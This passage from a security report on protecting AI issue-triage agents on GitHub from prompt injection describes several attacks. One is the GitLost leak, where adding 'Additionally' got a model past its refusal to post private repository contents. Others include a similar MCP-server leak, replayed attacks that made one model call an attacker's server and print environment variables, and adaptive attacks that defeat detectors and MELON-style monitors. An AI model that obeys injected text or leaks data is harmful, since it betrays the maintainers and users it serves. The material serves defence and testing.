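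A project should test these limits in a real workflow, because simulations can mispredict which attacks will work. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 attack channels live and compared the results with the predictions of three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 14 channels that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo missed ten, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. An attack that printed a live credential on GitHub, for example, printed nothing in the simulation because the simulated shells had no saved token.

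### The codex labeller, rebuilt

The labeller in openai/codex already separates reading from writing. But its first job gives the model a shell, and its second job applies any label the model names. A stricter version for a project with 12 labels could work like this:

1. Someone opens an issue. In the first job, a short program sends the title, the body and the list of labels to a model that has no tools.
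2. The model replies with up to three labels from the list. The program passes this reply to the second job.
3. The second job starts on a fresh machine, with a token that can write to issues. It receives the reply but never the issue's text. Its script holds its own copy of the 12 labels, and checks that the reply contains no more than three different entries and that every entry is in that copy.
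4. If the reply passes, the script adds the labels to the issue whose number GitHub recorded in the event. Otherwise it adds nothing and leaves the issue for a maintainer.

The first job still has an API key, but only the program can use it. The model only receives and returns text, so it cannot read the key. The program must never paste the issue into a shell command, because that would allow script injection.

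The hidden instructions that Nakibly and Babo found in gemini-cli issue #28575 would fail here because this model has no shell and the second job would discard any reply containing anything except the 12 labels.

The number of replies that the second job can accept is small enough to count:

C(12,0) + C(12,1) + C(12,2) + C(12,3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299

One choice among 299 carries at most log₂ 299 ≈ 8.2 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Free text can carry far more. Even two letters or digits allow 3,844 combinations if capitals count separately, and a short comment can hold an entire API key. A comment can also include a link to malicious software or false advice to users, so a free-text reply can cause harm even if the agent has no secrets.

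A limit of 8.2 bits per issue slows a leak but doesn't prevent it. If a project restricted only the output and the agent could still read a secret of 40 random letters and digits (about 238 bits), an attacker could in principle recover it from the labels on 29 issues. This wouldn't work for a workflow token, which expires with the job, but an API key could last long enough. The rebuilt labeller avoids the problem because the model never has the secret.

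The remaining risk is a wrong label. An outsider can still try to get any of the 299 results, and the count doesn't measure how harmful the worst one is. Even a classifier that can answer only "pass" or "block" may open a security gate with a false "pass". Maintainers should therefore leave out any label that closes an issue, marks it as approved, wakes an engineer or starts a more powerful agent.

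This design can do more than label. If the model chooses "missing information", the second job can post a request that a maintainer wrote in advance. To look for duplicates, an ordinary search program could find the five most similar issues and give their text to the model, which would return the number of one of them or "none". The second job would check that the answer is one of those six. Old issues may contain hostile text too, but it could only affect which of the six answers the model returns.

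The rebuilt labeller can't write a helpful answer to an unusual question, search the code or reproduce a bug. A project that wants these features has to give the agent more access, or let a maintainer start a stronger agent after reading the issue.

### Passing only the issue number

Wang and colleagues advise passing the model only an issue number, so that the workflow doesn't paste a stranger's words into the maintainers' instructions. The model then gets the issue text through a tool call, which gives it a better clue that the text is data. A filter can also inspect the text before the model receives it.

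However, the model still reads the same words when the agent fetches the issue text, and RyotaK's fake error message reached Anthropic's triage agent through fetched text. Fetching also requires a tool that the rebuilt labeller does without, and an outsider may edit the issue between the trigger and the fetch.

Fetching the text with a tool is tidier for an agent that needs tools anyway, but a labeller gains little from it. The labeller's program can put the text in the prompt, because an injection there can affect only the choice of labels. Wang and colleagues' condition about constrained commands matters more than how the text reaches the agent.

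### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built many of these restrictions into GitHub Agentic Workflows. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company states its starting assumption: an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse legitimate channels to do so. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. A maintainer writes the workflow in Markdown. A compiler converts it into an ordinary workflow file, pins each action to an exact version and, in strict mode, rejects write permissions for the agent.
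2. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub. Its web traffic passes through a firewall that permits only listed addresses.
3. When the agent wants to change something, the system stores the request in a file and doesn't act on it yet. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.
4. Fixed filters check the requests, and a separate job asks a second model to look for threats.
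5. Further jobs carry out the approved requests. Each has write permission only for its own kind of change.

The workflow's author chooses which changes the agent may request, and how many. GitHub's *Example* lists options such as labelling, commenting on or closing an issue, and opening or merging a pull request. A triage project can permit only labelling, but should still check each label against a fixed list.

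GitHub keeps the model's key in a separate container that forwards the agent's calls to the model, so the agent can't copy the key. But GitHub warns against relying on this setup to identify the caller if other code is running in the agent's container, which means injected code may still be able to make calls at the project's expense.

GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from an agent trades some usefulness for security. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the runner, so GitHub lets the agent see the runner's files, mostly read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones. An agent that only labels issues needs none of those files, so a project that uses it just for labelling adopts a system designed for harder tasks.

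The threat check is weaker than the barriers around it. It uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, and receives both the agent's output and the original prompt. If that prompt contains the hostile issue, the same text could influence both the agent and the check. According to GitHub's overview of the product, a project can also configure the check so that findings prompt a review instead of blocking the run. The check's job can't write to the repository, so if it misses an attack, only requests that the workflow already permits can get through.

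The filter for secrets has a narrower gap. It searches the run's files for exact copies of known secrets, so it would miss a secret that the agent had encoded, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. Keeping secrets out of the container protects them better.

The architecture doesn't remove the cache problem either. In GitHub's diagram of a run, the agent's job restores a cache before the model starts and saves one afterwards, before the threat check. A project that adopts the system should still stop its release jobs from restoring cached files.

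### Whose words the agent reads

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a gateway filters untrusted content by checking the result of each GitHub tool call and removing anything below the project's chosen trust level. The levels in the table come from GitHub's reference page on this filter, and the suggested uses come from that page and GitHub Next.

| Level | What the agent can see | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
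| merged | Merged pull requests and code on the default branch | Code review and refactoring |
| approved | Also content from owners, members and collaborators | Work for maintainers |
| unapproved | Also content from other contributors, including first-time ones | Community triage |
| none | Content from everyone except blocked users | Spam detection |

Public repositories default to "approved", so a triage agent needs a lower setting. The "unapproved" level is lower but still excludes people with no association to the project. Such accounts posted most of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, but honest users reporting their first bug have no association either, so this setting would leave much of the queue unsorted.

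A spam detector has to use the "none" setting, and GitHub tells projects that choose this setting to review the agent's outputs before applying them. That removes some of the benefit of automation. It seems reasonable to read this advice as letting the agent apply a harmless label from a fixed list without review, as long as the project reviews everything else.

The filter acts on tool results, so it doesn't cover text that the workflow puts straight into the prompt. Fetching the issue by number therefore has a practical advantage, at least for an agent that works only for trusted people.

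A triage agent's list of allowed labels should never include approval labels, which maintainers add to let a particular issue through the filter. GitHub Next's example uses two approval labels, "agent-approved" and "triaged", and a project might easily let its triage agent apply the second. GitHub's rule promotes any issue that carries a listed approval label, so an outsider who steered the triage agent could get hostile text approved for every other agent that relies on the label.

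### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack that got past these defences. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in GitHub Agentic Workflows that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public test repository. It looked like a request from a vice-president of sales who had just met a customer, and it asked in ordinary English for the contents of a README file. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README from the public repository and from a private one called testlocal, then posted both in a public comment.

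The model didn't comply at first. Levi tried several variations and found that adding the word "Additionally" led it to reframe its answer instead of refusing. A single added word can therefore be enough to get past a refusal, although Levi gives no success rate for either wording.

Levi stresses that the attacker needed no coding skill, access or credentials. That's true of the attacker, but the organisation had to have set up several things first:

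- The workflow processed issues from outsiders, and something assigned the hostile one. Levi's tests also worked with other triggers.
- The agent had a credential for private repositories. According to GitHub's page on its reading tools, an agent can by default read the current repository and public ones, and a project has to add a credential before it can read other private ones.
- The project had not limited the agent to certain repositories. The relevant setting, allowed-repos, defaults to everything the credential can reach.
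- The agent could post free text in public.

Removing either the credential or the comment would have prevented the leak. Setting allowed-repos to "current" would also have kept the agent's GitHub tools out of the private repository. For most triage projects, the easiest change is to leave out the credential, because sorting public issues rarely requires access to private code.

The read-only agent and the separate write job worked as designed, and the write job posted a type of comment that the workflow allowed. A filter that searches for known secrets, such as passwords, had nothing to match in a README. The threat check was also supposed to catch policy violations, but a model would have had to recognise that this paragraph of documentation was private.

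Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the case as a misconfigured workflow, while Noma calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. "Misconfigured" is more accurate, since an administrator had to grant the access. GitHub still shares the blame, because a credential added for one private repository exposes every other repository it covers unless the project also changes a default setting. Noma ran the test in its own repositories, and nobody has shown that an attacker used the method on a real organisation.

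Noma told GitHub before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note when the news broke and didn't answer questions from The Register. Kiteworks writes in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure, and that Noma thinks the design flaw remains.

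SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's recommendations. Two of them, giving the agent minimal permissions and limiting what it can post publicly, would have stopped this attack. A third, sanitising input, would probably have helped less, because the issue contained polite, well-formed English with no code or unusual characters to remove.

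### The same leak in May 2025

Researchers had demonstrated a similar leak more than a year earlier by attacking GitHub's MCP server. The server lets an AI assistant read and change repositories through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner with the attack.

An attacker files an issue in someone's public repository. In the demonstration, the attacker used the issue to praise the project, complain that its author deserved more recognition, and ask for information from all the author's repositories to be added to the public README. Nothing happens until the owner asks an assistant to look at the open issues. According to BeyondMachines, the assistant then reads the issue, collects the private data and publishes it in a pull request on the public repository.

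Both cases meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, but they differ in how the agent starts. The MCP attack could begin only when a person asked about the issues, and that person might have noticed the strange pull request. The GitLost workflow ran automatically, so nobody had to be present.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added secret scanning to its MCP server and warned that the feature wouldn't stop leaks of data that isn't a secret. Such data includes private source code and private READMEs.

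### Keeping private data out of public replies

Tracking where information comes from could close the gap. GitHub Next describes decentralised information flow control, which gives every agent and every piece of data two labels (separate from issue labels). A secrecy label records which private sources are involved, and an integrity label records how trustworthy the content is.

Let S(a) be the agent's secrecy label, which is a set of tags, and S(r) the label of the resource it tries to read or change. The agent may read only if S(r) ⊆ S(a), so an agent that can read testlocal must already carry the tag for testlocal. It may write only if S(a) ⊆ S(r). A public issue has no secrecy tags, so in the GitLost case the write test would have been {testlocal} ⊆ ∅, which is false, and the system would have refused the comment whatever the model's output.

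GitHub's filter for trusted authors uses the integrity half of this scheme. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system tracks secrecy but doesn't yet enforce it, so filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". If the system enforced secrecy, an agent with access to a private repository couldn't post anything on a public issue, not even a harmless answer. The organisation would need separate agents for public triage and private work, which is sensible anyway.

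*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to individual pieces of data in a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of each value and checks a policy before every action. A policy against putting private data in public comments would block GitLost but still let the agent post comments based on public information.

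A labeller performs the same steps for every issue, so maintainers can write the program once by hand, as in the rebuilt labeller. Having a model rewrite it for each issue would add expense without making it safer. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that receives varied requests from maintainers, such as finding every report about a certain crash and comparing each one with private test results. CaMeL wouldn't prevent a wrong label in either case, because the label legitimately depends on the outsider's text.

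### Which design patterns suit triage

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects simpler designs. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Labelling suits the action-selector pattern, which the rebuilt labeller nearly follows. In this pattern, the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees what they return.

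Duplicate detection suits the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call compares the new issue with each old one and returns only "same" or "different", and an ordinary program combines the answers. A hostile old issue can then affect only its own comparison, whereas in a shared prompt it could affect all of them. A hostile new issue can still affect every comparison, and the project pays for more model calls.

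Plan-then-execute, in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions before reading anything untrusted, is less useful to a triage project. It stops an issue from adding a new step, but the issue's text can still influence the content of the planned steps. If the plan ends with "post a reply", the person who submitted the issue may be able to shape the reply.

Context minimisation removes the untrusted text before the model produces its answer. An agent could choose a help topic from a fixed list, discard the issue, and write a reply from the project's documentation alone. This is safe and adequate for common questions. But a bug report is mostly useful for its details, and the reply can no longer address them.

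Reproducing a bug is the hardest task to fit into any of these designs, because the agent has to carry out steps written by an outsider. A rule that untrusted text must never determine the agent's actions would prohibit the task entirely. The practical alternative is to run the steps on a disposable machine with no secrets, no write access and no access to other jobs, and to let it return only "reproduced", "not reproduced" or "unclear". An attacker who controls the steps could still fake the result, so a maintainer should treat it as a reason to look at the issue, not as proof that the bug exists.

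## Filters, prompt wording and the model's own resistance

Even a labeller without shell access or secrets can apply the wrong label if an outsider misleads its model, and an agent that writes replies can do more harm. Projects therefore also try to make the model harder to fool. They remove hidden text, mark the untrusted part of the prompt, add warnings, run a detector over each issue, or choose a model whose developer trained it to resist injections. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but they don't limit the damage if one succeeds.

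### Why a warning is not a boundary

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat the issue as data and ignore any instructions in it. Projects often add delimiters to mark where the outsider's text begins and ends. Spotlighting extends this by marking trusted and untrusted text differently and explaining the difference to the model. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the maintainers' task after the issue, so the model reads the task last.

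An attacker can type the closing delimiter in an issue to make the rest of it look as if the maintainers wrote it. A program can prevent this by deleting the delimiter wherever it appears in the issue, as Nakibly and Babo did in their own classifiers. But the model still reads everything between the markers, and its training determines how far the prompt's warning outweighs the outsider's text. GitHub enforces the limits of a read-only token outside the model, so they hold even if the model follows the attacker's text.

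In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two such prompts, spotlighting and sandwiching, on AgentDojo, one of the simulated benchmarks that Isbarov and colleagues compared with live workflows. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these prompts, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.

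One attack on sandwiching presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help, because the model treats those steps as part of the task. Khan used the same idea in a test issue for Cline, which instructed the agent to install a helper package before continuing the triage.

Markers can also make a model less useful. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge in which participants could adapt their attacks, almost every attack failed against Phi-3, a small model, when it used spotlighting with long prompts. The paper suggests that the complex formatting may have confused the model. A project should therefore check that its agent still sorts ordinary issues correctly before attributing a low attack success rate to the markers.

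A warning is still worth including because it takes only a few words and may stop careless attacks, but it doesn't justify giving the agent more access.

### Forty-three real attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their census against five models. Each model received the title and raw text of the hostile item, along with a short prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The model could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add labels or post a comment. The tools were mocks, so the researchers recorded these requests without carrying them out.

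Each model responded once to the raw text and once to the same text without HTML comments, for 430 responses in total. An action counted as following the attack only if the model took it when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed. This rule excluded ordinary steps, such as listing a folder. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the responses first. The researchers then checked every response it had marked as compliant and searched the others for the attackers' commands, addresses and labels.

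The counts below are out of 43.

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight of the 43 attacks in the census (19 per cent), one of them only in part. It followed seven of the 17 attacks on triage agents (41 per cent) and one of the other 26. In response to one attack on the codex labeller, Luna called the attacker's server and printed environment variables.

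Luna followed four of eight instructions aimed at forging a verdict and four of 19 aimed at stealing secrets. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a labeller's job is to apply labels, and forging a verdict requires nothing out of the ordinary.

Triage usually runs on small, fast models because the agent runs on every new issue and outsiders control how many there are. Most issues need only a label, so paying for the strongest model each time is hard to justify. Nakibly and Babo likewise used Luna for the first screening in their census and the stronger Terra only for what Luna had flagged.

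However, a small model isn't necessarily easy to fool. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed none of the attacks and only once failed to answer. A project choosing a cheap model should compare candidates on hostile issues as well as ordinary ones.

The four zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. An attack that works once in 20 attempts would usually fail a single trial, and no successes in 43 trials is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7 per cent. The researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone. The attackers had also written their text for particular workflows and couldn't revise it when one of these models resisted.

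Some of Luna's eight failures might have done no damage in practice, because a sandbox could have blocked the commands Luna requested. Nakibly and Babo say their results show that the attacks are more than theoretical but do not predict how often they succeed.

### When the model gives no answer

Opus resisted every attack, but in 22 of the 43 cases it did so by returning nothing, which would have left the issue unlabeled. Six of its refusals remained after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of the visible content. Sonnet returned nothing 16 times, but it often did better by completing the legitimate task and pointing out the injection.

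A refusal does a project little harm if it only leaves a fake bug report unlabeled. Refusals matter more when an agent reads text from several people at once. An attacker might hide an instruction in a comment on someone else's genuine report so that the agent refuses to process it. Nakibly and Babo didn't test this, but it would be an easy way to keep a report out of the queue. A project can limit the harm by sending a maintainer every issue the agent doesn't answer. A security gate should treat a missing answer as a failure to pass.

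A refusal also costs money. Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack they call "denial of wallet", which fills a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters to run up the owner's model bill. One run in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied cost $1.11, and one in which it refused cost $0.32.

The attack worked against all four agents tested. 100 such pull requests would cost the owner an estimated $32 to $111, before any limits the platform might impose. Checking the length of the text before it reaches the model would reduce this cost, but would also reject some long, legitimate submissions.

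### Removing hidden text

None of the five models followed any attack after Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments. This was almost guaranteed, because their census had looked only for instructions in HTML comments and removing the comments removed the attacks. The replay therefore provides no evidence about instructions in visible text. The hostile issue at Cline carried its instructions in the title, and the GitLost issue was an ordinary-looking request.

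The filter works well on text that is actually hidden. An ordinary program can strip HTML comments before the model reads anything, and it removes them however they are worded. The program should leave code blocks alone, because GitHub displays comments there and a bug report about a web page may need them. It also has to filter every route to the model, because an agent that later fetches the raw issue with another tool will see the hidden comments.

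A project can strip hidden text from everyone or only from outsiders. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent receives no HTML comments, whoever wrote them, so markers and settings that a project puts in comments don't work either. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, and their census gives a rough estimate of how much harmless text each approach would remove.

| What the filter removes | Attacks removed, of 43 | Harmless findings lost, of 2,238 |
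|---|---|---|
| All hidden text | 43 | 2,238 |
| Hidden text from accounts with no association to the project | 29 | 66 |

Most of the attacks the second filter would miss were the bait issues that one account filed in its own repositories. Anyone who sends an agent into an unfamiliar repository should therefore treat its owner as an outsider too.

An agent that only labels new issues rarely needs hidden text, so stripping all of it is simpler than filtering by author and probably does no harm. Filtering by author suits agents that also read the project's own coordination markers.

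An author filter can fail when a trusted account relays text from an outsider. For example, a filter with the Discord bot on its trusted list would have let through the hidden request for a million points. Projects should treat relayed text as coming from an outsider, whichever account posts it.

### What detectors catch and miss

An injection detector reads each submission and flags apparent attempts to steer the model. The simplest kind searches for suspicious phrases, and in the census's one-month trial 116 of its 123 matches were false alarms. A detector that uses a language model can judge meaning as well as wording, but it also raised mostly false alarms. The stronger of the census's two models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, not counting template text, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of them (3 per cent).

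The other 987 included 830 that contained nothing aimed at an agent that met the census's rules, and 101 that were projects' own coordination markers, whose commanding tone resembles an attack's. The model also left the label off 11 of the 43 real attacks, classifying them instead as attempts to steer an agent's writing.

These figures make detectors look worse than they would be for a single project. Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, but the 987 false labels across the whole census come to about seven per million items. A project with 10,000 new issues a year would rarely see one, though a project that discusses security or uses hidden markers would see more. False alarms are easy to accept if they only send the issue to a maintainer.

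The models in the census screened for hidden instructions. Instructions in visible text are harder to screen for, because legitimate bug reports are also full of commands and steps to follow.

The attacks detectors miss are the bigger problem. Detectors have practical value, since in *LLMail-Inject* they blocked many attacks that had already made the model call a tool. But Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested. One of their successful injections resembled a routine company rule about record-keeping, with no visible attempt to override anything. A detector strict enough to catch such text would also flag many legitimate messages.

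### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attack scenarios on live GitHub workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each run, their tool GitInject creates a temporary repository, installs the workflow and its secrets, and submits the hostile issue or pull request. In most scenarios, it checks through GitHub's API whether the attack changed or revealed anything. If an attack was meant to make a code review miss a planted flaw, a language model judged the result and the researchers checked it. They ran each scenario five times, and at least one serious attack worked against every provider.

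The team tested three agents against two attacks placed in the text of an issue, and only one of the six combinations worked. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led Cline's agent to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. The agent was running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and already old model. Claude's triage workflow resisted both attacks with all three models tested, even though anyone could start it and its tools were unrestricted.

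The results for configuration files were much worse. In these attacks, an outsider adds a file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md to a pull request, the workflow copies the proposed code onto the runner, and the agent loads the file as the project's own instructions. Seven of the nine models followed both attacks delivered this way. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them. The team also tested the same instructions in the pull request's description. In ten of 14 comparisons across the seven vulnerable models, the instructions worked in the file but failed in the description.

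The high success rate for configuration files is therefore weak evidence about issue triage. An agent that reads issues and loads files only from the project's main branch never receives an outsider's unmerged CLAUDE.md. It is still at risk if an issue can cause it to write such a file, as happened in OpenAI's duplicate finder.

Apart from denial of wallet, attacks in pull request descriptions worked only against GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini Flash models. These are small or fast models, like Luna, but so is Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted the same kinds of attack.

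GitInject tested ten paraphrases of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see whether the exact wording mattered. All 20 failed when placed in the pull request description and worked when placed in the configuration file. But the paraphrases kept the original attack ideas. RyotaK used a different idea, the fake error message, and got Claude to run commands in Anthropic's own triage workflow. The failures in GitInject show only that particular attacks didn't work, not that a workflow is safe.

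Filtering files has drawbacks too. In the team's defence tests, all nine pull request attacks succeeded when there was no defence. When the workflow deleted every Markdown file from the proposed code, only three succeeded, but the agent also failed one of five ordinary review tasks.

The two simulated benchmarks that missed every attack channel that worked live still agreed with the live results 79.7 per cent of the time. AgentDojo missed 71 per cent of those channels and agreed 73.9 per cent of the time. The other two scored higher because they predicted that every channel would fail, and most did. A simulated test can therefore have high accuracy without ever detecting a successful attack.

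### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works, sees which attempts fail and revises the next one. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks. The table shows the defences most relevant to triage.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
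| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect models from new ones.

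MELON checks the agent's behaviour instead of the material's wording. It runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to the material, because the second run doesn't include the user's request. Attackers defeated it by adding a note telling any system summarising the material to ignore the malicious instructions, so the harmful call appeared only in the first run.

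The researchers gave their attacks large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, fed the detector's confidence scores back to the attacker. They tested whether a defence could be broken and didn't measure how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

Results from weaker attackers are less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small model, under several defences. The highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. The defences that had done best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of the adaptive ones.

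Attacks on triage agents are unusually easy to test in advance. A public workflow file often contains the full prompt and names the model, so an attacker can copy the workflow and test it with their own API key, as Khan did with Cline's. GitInject can rebuild a workflow's prompt on an ordinary computer and try an attack in under five seconds, compared with one or two minutes for a live run. An attacker could test hundreds of versions this way and submit only the best one, so the project's maintainers would see a single issue.

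*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. It tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's replies, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

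Such a check is more reliable when it uses a fixed list of labels than when it searches for known secrets. Guan evaded a search for known secrets by having Copilot encode the secrets.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences which survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties that are hard for an attacker to change, such as where the text came from. This supports filtering hidden text by author, because an outsider can reword an issue as often as they like but can't easily change the relationship to the project that GitHub records for their account.

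### What the system cards report

Developers publish results from their own injection tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. The figures below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They measure how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

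| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The other GPT-5.6 models, including Terra, did worse than Sol. Terra followed none of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay, but that probably reflects the choice of attacks and the limit of one response per attack more than the model's own resistance.

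Training has clearly improved resistance. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. The single-attempt figure for Opus 5 is 0.2 per cent. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests may differ in difficulty, but Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same test.

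The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Opus 5 has since resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but those tests don't show how it would handle a forged maintainer's note in an issue.

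VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that they used different benchmarks and published different kinds of document, so their figures can't be compared directly. The Gray Swan results come from a single test, but the comparison appears in the system card of the company whose model came first.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

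Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for such attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. People attacking a public triage workflow have much of the same information. In most scenarios, participants also had to hide the attack from the user who read the agent's final answer. Someone stealing a token through an unattended triage agent doesn't have to do this, so the real success rate for triage could be higher.

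A project that wants a figure for its own agent will have to measure it. Nakibly and Babo have published the text of the attacks they found, and Isbarov and colleagues have released their scenarios and the tool that runs them. Maintainers can try both on a private copy of their workflow, with test credentials and the model they normally use. They should run each attack several times and revise the ones that fail, as an attacker would.
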